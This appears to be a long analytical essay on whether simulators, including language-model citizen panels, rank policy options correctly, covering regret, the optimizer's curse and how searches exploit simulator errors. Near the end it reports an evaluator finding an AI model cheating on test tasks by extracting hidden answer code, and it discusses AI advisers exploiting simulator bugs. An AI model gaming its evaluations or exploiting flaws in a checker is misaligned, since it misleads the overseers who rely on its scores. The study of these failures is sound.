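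A Dutch project addresses the gap between supporting a policy and acting on it. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) models tenants whose landlords might renovate their homes to save energy. Each simulated tenant has one profile for the benefits they value, such as comfort, and another for what puts them off, such as a rent increase or having to move out temporarily. The researchers compared the simulated answers with about 40,500 survey answers from 1,068 real tenants and found that adding the profiles consistently improved accuracy.

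Including these obstacles makes sense, because they often stop people from taking up an offer they like. But the test covers survey answers, and it didn't vary the offer between tenants. The prompt also tells the model to lean negative when costs are clear and positive when direct benefits are clear. If someone used the simulation to compare two renovation plans, part of the predicted difference would come from that instruction. A better test would offer each tenant one of the plans at random and compare how many agreed to each with the simulation's predictions.

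GPS-Bench compares simulations with the policy record. It scores predictions of whether a measure passes by averaging the accuracy on measures that passed and the accuracy on those that failed. Le and colleagues report 0.80 for a model given only the bill and 0.89 for one also given information about earlier events. Predicting from the bill's jurisdiction alone scores 0.86, so much of the models' apparent skill could come from differences in how often governments pass measures.

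Predicting which groups a measure helped or harmed is closer to what a policy score needs. One model considering all the groups together scored 0.77 out of 1 on this task. Simulating each group as a separate agent lowered the score to 0.65, and letting the agents exchange messages over three rounds raised it only to 0.70. At least without extra training, the simulation that looked more like real politics was less accurate than a single forecast. The benchmark does not score the actions the agents predict for each group or the steps by which a measure is supposed to have its effect, so an adviser could get full marks with a wrong explanation of why a law would work.

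### A panel that hardly changed its mind

The Korean study is unusual because it compares a simulated change of opinion with a real one. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who chose a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start. The figure was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day discussion.

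*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used 498 agents, built from real respondents' records, and six language models, including GPT-6 Sol. At the start, between 29% and 89% of agents wanted to resume, depending on the model. Reading short summaries of both sides' arguments reduced support for resuming in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, but slightly raised it among the real panel. By the end of the discussions, a majority in each of the six simulated panels favored halting.

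An adviser who told the government that an informed public would want to halt construction would have scored well in every one of these simulations, but the real panel recommended the opposite. Agreement between the six models would have made the score look more reliable than it was. Assuming that nobody would change their mind after the panel's first survey would have come within about 2 points of the final result.

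The test was somewhat unfair to the models, because the agents had only five facts about each person and held much thinner discussions than the real panel, which spent three days with experts and moderators. But not knowing the outcome doesn't explain the models' poor results. When the researchers asked them directly, without a person to imitate, all six correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction.

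## When a simulator with wrong magnitudes still ranks options correctly

In the survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, yet its predictions correlated strongly with them. A health service choosing which of ten leaflets to send out may not mind the doubling, as long as the best leaflet still ranks first. Whether it ranks first depends mainly on how the errors differ between leaflets.

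### When the order survives

A simulator ranks options correctly if it distorts all their values in the same way and preserves their order. If $S(p) = h(V(p))$ and $h$ is strictly increasing, the option with the highest real value also has the highest simulated value, however wrong the numbers are. Simulators X and Y, in the earlier example about businesses using AI, kept the right order for this reason. But $h$ has to be the same for all the options. A simulator that doubles the effect of a pro-cycling campaign but gets the effect of a cycle lane right can easily rank the campaign first by mistake.

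The ranking also stays correct if the errors are small compared with the gaps between options. If no simulated value is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the simulator cannot reverse the order of two options whose true values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. With errors of up to 3 points, it will always rank an option worth 47 above one worth 40, but it might rank one worth 40 above one worth 45. For a new policy, though, nobody knows $\varepsilon$, and the best available guess comes from the simulator's errors on similar past policies.

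### How costs break the order

Even a simulator that distorts every effect equally can lead to the wrong choice when the options have different costs. In this invented example, the simulator doubles the effects of both options, and the analyst knows both costs exactly.

| Option | Real effect | Cost | Real net value | Simulated effect | Simulated net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
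| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The simulator ranks the effects correctly, since A does have the larger one. But B is the better buy, and the simulator prefers A. If the simulator multiplies effects by $k$, it prefers A whenever

$$4k - 3 > 2k - 0.5$$

which means whenever $k$ is above 1.25. An overestimate of slightly more than 25% is therefore enough to change the recommendation. Exaggerated effects favour expensive options in general, because the costs stay the same size while the benefits grow. Side effects work like costs if the analyst estimates them separately from the main effect.

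### What a correlation is worth

Studies that compare simulated with real effects usually report a correlation rather than how often the simulator would pick the right option. If simulated and real values are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, with a straight-line relationship between them), the formula used above for business games, $1/2 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, gives the chance that the simulator orders a random pair of options correctly. A correlation of 0.85, about the level in the survey experiments, gives 82%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

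The formula assumes that both options come from the set researchers used to measure the correlation. A government normally chooses from a much narrower set, where the correlation may be lower. In another invented example, a simulator predicts how much each of six leaflets would change behaviour.

| Leaflet | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Recycling 2 | 10 | 10 |
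| Recycling 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Blood donation 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Blood donation 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood donation 3 | 3 | 1 |

Across all six leaflets the correlation is 0.92, because the simulator correctly predicts that recycling is easier to influence than blood donation. But within each topic the correlation is −1, so anyone who used the simulator to choose a leaflet on either topic would pick the worst of the three.

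Researchers often pool results because a single menu contains too few options. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, because rank statistics are unstable with only four methods per task. A pooled correlation can be high just because some tasks are easy in both the simulator and the real world, so it helps that the benchmark also measures ranking errors within each task.

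### Regret

A rank correlation gives equal weight to all ranking mistakes that involve the same number of places, but most of those mistakes don't matter to someone who has to choose one option.

| Option | Real value | Rank in simulator P | Rank in simulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 38 | 2 | 4 |

Q has the much better rank correlation, 0.8 compared with 0.2 for P. But P recommends A, which is the best option, while Q recommends B and loses 10 points. This loss is the regret,

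$$\text{regret} = \max_p V(p) - V(\hat p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the option with the highest simulated value. Regret can't exceed the difference between the errors on the chosen option and the best one, so a simulator whose errors never exceed 3 points can cost its user at most 6.

For jointly normal values there is also a simple link between regret and correlation. If the options in a menu have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average regret is

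$$(1 - r)\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average lead, in standard deviations, of the best of $n$ options over the mean. For ten options $m_n$ is about 1.54. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, the best option is on average 3.1 points better than a random one. A simulator with a correlation of 0.85 within the menu would lose about 0.5 of those points, and one with a correlation of 0.4 would lose about 1.8. Even a weak simulator therefore beats choosing at random, provided that running it costs less than the gain.

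### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, published case projections varied so widely that people questioned whether the models were useful. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, re-ran 37 of the models, starting each with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the models projected between 184 and 9,887 cases.

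The team then simulated five measures in each model, assuming that each measure would change the rates it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals came first in 22 models and was among the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community came first in ten models and was among the top two in 33. Increasing hospitalisation did not come first in any model.

The models agree a lot given that their case numbers differ by a factor of more than 50, but 15 of the 37 ranked something other than safer funerals first. The top-ranked measure also varied with model structure. Six of the eight models that explicitly represent both hospitals and funerals ranked reducing community transmission first. Many of the models that ranked safer funerals first did not include funerals, so the team had to decide how to represent the measure, and they acknowledge that these choices may have made the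 comparison less fair.

Li and colleagues estimated that knowing which model was right before choosing a measure would reduce expected cases by 11%. This is an average regret, calculated as if one of the 37 models were true. Knowing the right structure would provide 82% of the gain, and knowing only whether the outbreak would be large or small would provide 12%. The public argument about case numbers was therefore mostly about something that had little influence on the choice of measure.

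The assumption of equal 30% effects is harder to defend, because health workers might find it much easier to change burials than everyday contact. Reducing community transmission would rank first in 32 models if health workers could cut it by 50% while the other measures stayed at 30%. The analysis also leaves out costs. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, a follow-up on the same outbreak, includes them. It finds that the best measure also depends on the budget, and that a measure that works well against the disease may not be worth what it costs.

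### Reopening an American county

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023), 16 teams with 17 models projected what would happen over the six months from 15 May 2020 if a county of 100,000 people reopened its non-essential workplaces. These are the medians of the combined projections.

| Rule | Infections | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
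| Stay closed | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | about 16,000 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The individual models gave very different numbers of infections but generally ranked the rules in the same order. The order was also the same for deaths and peak hospital admissions, but it reversed for days closed. The models' results therefore could not show whether an adviser who recommended reopening at once had given bad advice, because that depends on how much an infection matters compared with a day of lost business.

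Before accepting these rankings, the teams had to make sure they were all simulating the same thing. In the first round, some had counted closed days from the first stay-at-home order and others from the start of the forecast. After a discussion, they agreed on definitions and ran the models again. Otherwise, their different definitions would have looked like scientific disagreement.

### Why agreement can be cheap

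Most people could have guessed, without the 17 models, that keeping workplaces closed for longer would reduce infections. Agreement among models is more informative when the correct ranking of the options is not obvious.

*When do we need multiple infectious disease models?* (Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model that differed in how fast the disease spread and how quickly people recovered. Each version ranked three options: doing nothing, cutting transmission by 30% (with masks, for example) and vaccinating about 1% of susceptible people a day. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), averaged 0.8 for randomly chosen sets of models. It fell to 0.19 when the researchers removed the option of doing nothing, which every model had ranked last.

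In random sets of six models, at least four recommended the same intervention 68% of the time, about as often as six coin tosses produce at least four heads or at least four tails (69%). Models with similar assumptions agreed far more often, with an average W of 0.75 even when doing nothing was excluded as an option.

The team also looked at 14 rounds of real projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Three quarters of the models agreed on the rank of the most optimistic scenario in 70% of cases, and the figure was the same for the most pessimistic. For the two scenarios in between, it was 37% and 33%. The models agreed on rankings more often than expected from the spread in their numbers, but they agreed most on the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, which a government rarely needs help to rank.

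None of this measures agreement with reality. If 37 models all assume that burial teams can cut transmission at funerals by 30%, their agreement isn't evidence that the teams can do it. In the Korean study, six language models all wrongly predicted that an informed public would want to halt construction of the reactors. The reopening study compared its projections with real data from 84 counties that stayed closed. Those counties had a median of 48 deaths, and the models had projected 73, with a wide range around it. This is a reasonable check on the level of deaths under one rule, but it doesn't test the ranking of the four rules.

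Some researchers combine models by voting. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* applies this to outbreaks, using only how each model ranks the interventions. Voting prevents a model that projects very high case numbers from dominating the result, as it could in an average. It doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the models share.

### When the objective changes the ranking

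Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries that detect it lose export markets until they are free of it again. Probert, Shea and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control*, used five established models to simulate an outbreak among 7,837 farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. They compared control strategies by their cost, the outbreak's duration and the number of animals culled.

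Killing all livestock within 3 km of an infected farm did very well on median duration in most of the models, but poorly on the other two measures. Vaccinating cattle within 10 km and later killing them also shortened the outbreak. In one model, that strategy's median cost was about £126 million, compared with £3 million if the vaccinated animals were kept alive.

The ranking also depended on the summary statistic. Culling only the infected farms ranked highly on median cost but badly on the risk of an extremely expensive outbreak in most models, because the disease sometimes spread faster than officials could respond. Recommending it would score well with a minister who cared about the typical outcome and badly with one who wanted to avoid a disaster, and better models would not remove that disagreement.

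Vaccinating within 10 km and letting the animals live did well on all three measures, so it seems to be safe advice whatever the objective, but it might lose its lead if the cost figure were more complete. That figure included only the vaccine and compensation for farmers. Probert and colleagues note that lost exports can be the largest cost for a country that sells a lot of meat abroad, and whether vaccinated animals are killed or allowed to live affects how a country regains its disease-free status.

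### Robots in simulation and in the real world

Robotics researchers, unlike epidemiologists, can try every option both in the simulator and in reality. Their options are control programs, and the outcome is usually how often the robot completes its task.

In an early comparison, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory in 3D and tested nine navigation programs in the simulated copy and on a real robot. With the simulator settings from a recent competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. On a measure that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order. One cause was that simulated robots could slide along walls after hitting them, while the real robot stopped.

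After the team changed the settings, the correlation for success rose to 0.844, and the number of reversed pairs on the route measure fell to five. They chose these settings to maximise the correlation, so the tuned simulator would probably do somewhat worse on new programs. A later study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), shows how much the match between simulation and real experiment matters. The correlation with real performance was −0.475 for a general benchmark and 0.895 for simulations that closely copied the real experiments.

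Recent comparisons mostly report good rankings, and several use a measure close to regret. For each pair of programs in the wrong order, the violation is the real difference between their success rates. The mean maximum rank violation takes each program's largest violation and averages them:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\; |V_i - V_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

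*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that this measure accounts for how far apart the misranked programs really are, which a rank correlation ignores. In the earlier example with four options, the measure is 1.25 for simulator P and 5 for simulator Q, so the simulator with the lower regret also scores better here. Unlike regret, the measure also counts mistakes among options that nobody would choose.

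*DREAM* (2026) is the clearest case of a simulator that gets the magnitudes wrong but the order right. Its simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low for nearly every program, yet it ranked three programs correctly on both tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, but a program that is much better in the simulator is still likely to be better on the robot.

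Other simulators also get the levels nearly right. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates differed from real ones by 2.41 points on average. The only ranking error was a tie between two programs whose real results differed by a single success. Some of the newest simulators generate video of what the robot would see instead of calculating the physics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that one such simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a program. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared the simulated ranking of eight programs with a leaderboard of real tests and found a rank correlation of 0.970.

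These results are encouraging, but most involve a handful of programs, some of which differ widely in performance. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking against real tests on one task, where two programs succeeded and one failed both in simulation and in reality. Real tests are also noisy. If a program succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would often seem to misrank programs with similar success rates.

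The results are also weak evidence about simulators of public policy. Roboticists can put the same objects back in the same places and test another program, and they can repair the simulator when its results differ from the robot's. The 20 starting positions per task in *Interactive World Simulator* came from the range of situations its developers had trained it on. A new tax usually falls outside the range of past data, and the people who pay it may change their behaviour because they expect it to last.

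### Decisions that need the size of an effect

A correct ranking of measures doesn't show whether any of them is worth taking. In the Ebola model with the smallest outbreak, a perfect measure could prevent at most 184 cases among 10,000 people, while in the model with the largest, a good one might prevent thousands. Both models could rank safer funerals first and still support different decisions about whether to pay for burial teams.

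Deciding how much to spend requires even more accuracy. Suppose that spending $x$ million pounds on a campaign brings benefits worth £$4\sqrt{x}$ million. The best budget is £4 million, which brings benefits of £8 million and a net gain of £4 million. A simulator that predicts twice the real benefits would recommend £16 million. Spending that much would bring only £16 million in benefits, so the government would spend four times the best budget for no net gain, even though the simulator correctly predicted that a bigger campaign has a bigger effect.

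Some decisions depend on whether an outcome will cross a limit. For example, a factory might accept only robots that succeed at least 90% of the time. With errors like those in *DREAM*, a program that succeeds 92% of the time in reality would score between 78% and 85% in simulation, so the factory would reject it.

Hospital planners need to estimate risk as well as the typical outcome. In the reopening study, the median peak in hospital patients was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak in cases. But for a county with 200 beds, the chance of running out of beds was 11% if workplaces stayed closed and 34% if they reopened. Shea and colleagues found that single models usually projected a narrower range of outcomes than the combined projection. A county that relied on a single model might rank the two options correctly and still prepare too few beds.

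## How optimised advice exploits a simulator's errors

The Ebola and reopening studies each compared a handful of measures that people had chosen in advance. An AI adviser with access to a simulator can try thousands of options and recommend the one with the highest score. A simulator that is accurate enough to compare a few measures may be too inaccurate for a search this wide, because the search tends to find the options whose simulated scores are most inflated.

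### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this problem its name. In the simplest case, $N$ options all have the same real value, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each score is right on average. But the option with the highest score is the one with the largest error, so the simulator overrates the winner by an average of $s\,m_N$. The multiplier $m_N$ is the one in the earlier formula for average regret, and equals

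$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance of a value below $x$. The formula uses the fact that the largest error equals $x$ when any one of the $N$ errors is $x$ and the other $N-1$ are smaller.

Suppose a city has a familiar scheme that is truly worth 3 points, and the simulator scores it exactly. All the other ideas are worth nothing, but the simulator's errors in scoring them have a standard deviation of 1.

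| Worthless ideas in the search | Average score of the best one | Chance that it beats the good scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row, but it almost never misleads the city when there are three rival ideas and usually does when there are a thousand.

A simulator's errors are rarely independent across policies. A thousand versions of one tax schedule share most of their errors, so searching them is more like searching a few dozen unrelated options. But very large errors may be more common than a bell curve implies, which would make the problem worse.

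The overestimate shrinks as the options' real values move further apart. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, when the real values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time, and the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average. When they are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave the first overestimate as 0.22 because of an error in its simulation.

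A wider search can still improve the advice if real values vary and the simulator's errors are equally large for all options. The winner out of a thousand will then be better on average than the winner out of ten, though it will also fall further short of its score. The danger is greater when errors are larger for some options than for others, as in the city's case, because the search then favours the options that the simulator predicts least accurately.

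### Luck, missing data and bugs

An option can get a falsely high score by luck, by creating conditions the simulator has no data on, or by using a rule that doesn't exist in the real world. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many cases from programs that evolve through mutation and selection.

In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. After he fixed an earlier flaw in the test, the organisms began doing the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. A mutant that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing its single test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Scoring each policy option on one run of a simulator with random shocks is an equivalent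 mistake. Averaging many runs removes the luck of a single run, but not an error in the equations, which is the same in every run.

For *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They trained a neural network to imitate the game, then trained a player inside the imitation. In early experiments, the player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a player like this usually reaches situations missing from the recordings, where the imitation is wrong.

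A price model can fail in the same way. Suppose a city has charged between £2 and £4 an hour for parking, with 100 drivers parking at the lower price and 90 at the higher. A straight line through those points implies that revenue peaks at £11, where it would be £605 an hour compared with £360 at £4. An adviser told to maximise revenue would recommend £11, although nobody knows what drivers would do at that price.

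The third kind of false score comes from a bug or a convenient simplification. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Designs scored better if they put less force on the plane. The winning designs produced forces so large that the computer could not store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score. In reality, they would have destroyed the aircraft. Fixing one bug may not be enough. When physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, their search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After they corrected the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different law of physics.

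An optimiser could also exploit the free cash that the Bank of England's housing model gives to households that can't pay their mortgage. An adviser searching that model for the lending rule that makes the most families homeowners would have no reason to avoid loans that those families could never repay. Price-fixing in Vending-Bench is similar. People exploit such rules too, as when sponsors write a bill to suit an official budget model.

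*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, shows that some wrong rankings are nearly unavoidable. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real value of a policy $\pi$ and $J'(\pi)$ its value in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J'(\pi') > J'(\pi)$$

The proof covers decisions made step by step, where a policy sets the chance of each action in each situation. If an adviser can vary those chances continuously, such a pair exists unless the simulator's ranking of policies matches their real-world ranking, or all policies score the same either in the simulator or in the real world. The result doesn't show that a search will end on a wrongly ranked policy, or how much harm the mistake would do.

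### Proposals written to please a language model

When a language model simulates the respondents, an adviser can raise a policy's score without changing the policy, by describing it in words that draw more favourable answers. For example, two descriptions of the same bus plan might get very different levels of simulated support.

A study by Laurito and colleagues suggests that the effect can be large. They had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a model. Żatuchin's re-analysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), reports that the five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The models are old, and the human comparison is weak. According to *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an early version of the study, the judges were research assistants rather than real customers, and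 they did choose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers 60% of the time.

Żatuchin tested whether each model prefers its own writing in particular. Across products, papers and films, the extra preference was about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A proposal written to please one model will therefore probably please others too, so switching models may not reveal that it was written that way.

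The order of the options can matter as much as the wording. In the runs that recorded position, the order of the two texts decided the choice for a median of 40% of items. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time. Analysts can easily fix this by showing every pair in both orders. They can also reduce models' preference for their own work, though not eliminate it, by rewriting all the proposals in one style before scoring them. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting pairs of answers this way cut that preference by a third to a half.

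Arguments may be even harder to score than descriptions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgements with real outcomes on an online forum where people confirm whether a reply changed their view. Agreement was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An adviser who polished an argument until simulated citizens accepted it would have little reason to expect real citizens to accept it too.

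### Testing the optimised version on people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini. In the sales task, one trained model won 55.9% of simulated contests against its untrained version. Real people, asked which description would make them more likely to buy, chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%.

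The simulated gain therefore carried over almost exactly. But people were choosing between texts, not using the products. Another language model checked the pitches and flagged 2.6% as misrepresenting the product, up from 2.3%. One pitch advertised a silicone watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer could prefer that pitch and still be worse off. The rise in misrepresentation is much too small to explain a gain of 6 points, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as style.

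The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from an experiment with chatbots. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users, and two other language models marked each conversation. One simulated user was a language model told to act like a person, and another was trained on real people's messages to chatbots. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn.

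| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with a simulator not used in training | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 61.1 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user model based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good on the role-playing user's score, but people could tell them apart. The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points in the simulator, but with real people the study detected no improvement over the untrained assistant.

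Simulated users may be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users and found that the simulators made AI agents look more successful than they were. The simulated users gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users also expressed dissatisfaction.

These experiments show that a government could test an optimised message on a few hundred people before relying on its simulated score. They optimised different things, so they don't give a general rate at which simulated gains carry over to real people.

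### Defences and their costs

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every score towards what is typical for similar options, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If real values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best estimate is

$$\hat V(p) = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,\big[S(p)-\mu\big]$$

Suppose reforms of a certain kind usually yield about 2 points, with $\sigma = 1$, and the simulator's error has $s = 2$. A score of 10 then shrinks to 3.6. If $s$ is the same for all options, their order doesn't change, but the city may see that the top-scoring option isn't worth its cost. If $s$ is larger for untried options, their scores shrink more and the order can change.

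Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the options' own scores. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a similar paper a year later also used this method. But estimating the size of the simulator's error usually requires past comparisons with reality, which governments seldom have. Shrinking also does little against bugs, since a false score of 1,000 in this example would shrink to about 200 and still rank first.

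Another defence is to penalise uncertain predictions. The analyst runs each option in several versions of the simulator and scores it as

$$S_{\text{pen}}(p) = \bar S(p) - \lambda\,u(p)$$

where $\bar S(p)$ is the average result, $u(p)$ is the standard deviation between versions and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, treats such estimates of uncertainty as an important protection for programs that learn inside a learned model. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports that these programs still typically exploit the model's errors, but that handling uncertainty selectively reduces the problem.

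The penalty leads the government to reject good new ideas as well as bad ones. With $\lambda = 1$, a familiar reform that scores 5 with an uncertainty of 1 ties with a new one that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 4. With any larger $\lambda$, the familiar reform ranks higher, and the data may not be enough to determine which $\lambda$ is right. The method also fails when all versions make the same mistake. If every version of the housing model mistakenly hands out free cash, their scores for reckless loans will be similar, and the penalty will be small.

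Varying the simulator during the search makes it harder for an option to depend on one particular flaw. Ha and Schmidhuber did this by making their simulated version of the game more random. The scores below measure how long the player survived, up to a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
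| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the player with the best simulated score did slightly worse than random. At the lowest randomness setting, the simulated monsters never fired, so nearly any strategy would have looked perfect. Too much randomness also hurt, because the player could no longer learn much. The researchers could find the best setting only by testing the players in the real game, and a finance ministry can't test policies on the real economy that way.

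*LOGIGEN* (2026) found something similar with simulated users of an AI agent. When the simulated user was almost predictable, the agent's training score stayed high while its performance on a separate benchmark fell. A more varied simulated user prevented the decline. An analyst using a policy model could similarly vary every parameter that past data leave uncertain, then choose an option that does well across all the variations. This tends to favour cautious options, and it doesn't protect against flaws that no parameter controls.

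### A second simulator and a smaller search

An analyst can also keep a second simulator out of the search and use it only to score the winner. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's, the second score will be right on average. If the errors are equally large in both simulators and have a correlation of $\rho$, the second score will be too high by an average of $\rho$ times the first overestimate. For example, if $\rho$ were 0.6, the winner out of a thousand equal options, overrated by $3.24s$ in the first simulator, would still be overrated by about $1.9s$ in the second.

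This check partly worked in the chatbot experiment. The simulator not used in training correctly ranked the assistant trained with the role-playing user below the other trained assistant. But it still scored that assistant 12 points higher than the untrained version, an improvement that people didn't notice. Part of the reason may be that the same two language models marked the conversations in both tests. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents on nine simulated users, but warns that even simulators from different model families may share biases. The check would also miss any errors that the adviser shares with both simulators.

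The second simulator also has to stay hidden from the adviser. An adviser who can see a proposal's second score and try again is optimising against both simulators, so the optimizer's curse applies to the second score too.

Limiting the search is simpler. A government could allow only options within the range of past policies, or have its adviser plan one year ahead instead of ten and then reconsider. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used short plans that it revised at every step, and on the control task it examined, predicted results were close to actual ones. But the best option may lie outside the limits, or its benefits may take ten years to appear.

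Limiting how many proposals an adviser submits does not limit how many it tests in the simulator. If an AI adviser tests 1,000 options and submits only the best, that option's score owes as much to luck as if the adviser had submitted all 1,000 and the government had picked the top scorer. The government would have to record how often the adviser ran the simulator, or deny the adviser access to it.

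Where real trials are possible, researchers can use the search to find the simulator's weak points and then collect real data there. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends doing this for robots and retraining the simulator on the new data each time. Koster and colleagues did much the same with new players of their investment game. This is probably the best of these defences because it corrects the error instead of avoiding it, but a country can't try out a dozen pension systems to improve a model.

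### Deciding what counts as cheating

Analysts who spot an exploit still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

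| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

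METR had written rules about what was allowed in these software tasks, but policy simulators often have no such rules. The AI Economist's simulated workers lowered their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Real people might do the same, so a policy's score should include that behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe a lens design that beat the best known designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, although one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. An analyst who saw only the two scores could not tell which result to keep.

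## How legislation is written to fit official budget scores

People have rewritten policies to suit official budget models for decades. Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck surveyed the congressional staff who draft US laws and found that drafters routinely change a bill's text to meet a budget target. One told them that with tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score." Sarin (2025), in *Broken Budgeting*, cites the survey and notes that members of Congress often refuse to vote before seeing the official estimate.

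### What the score measures

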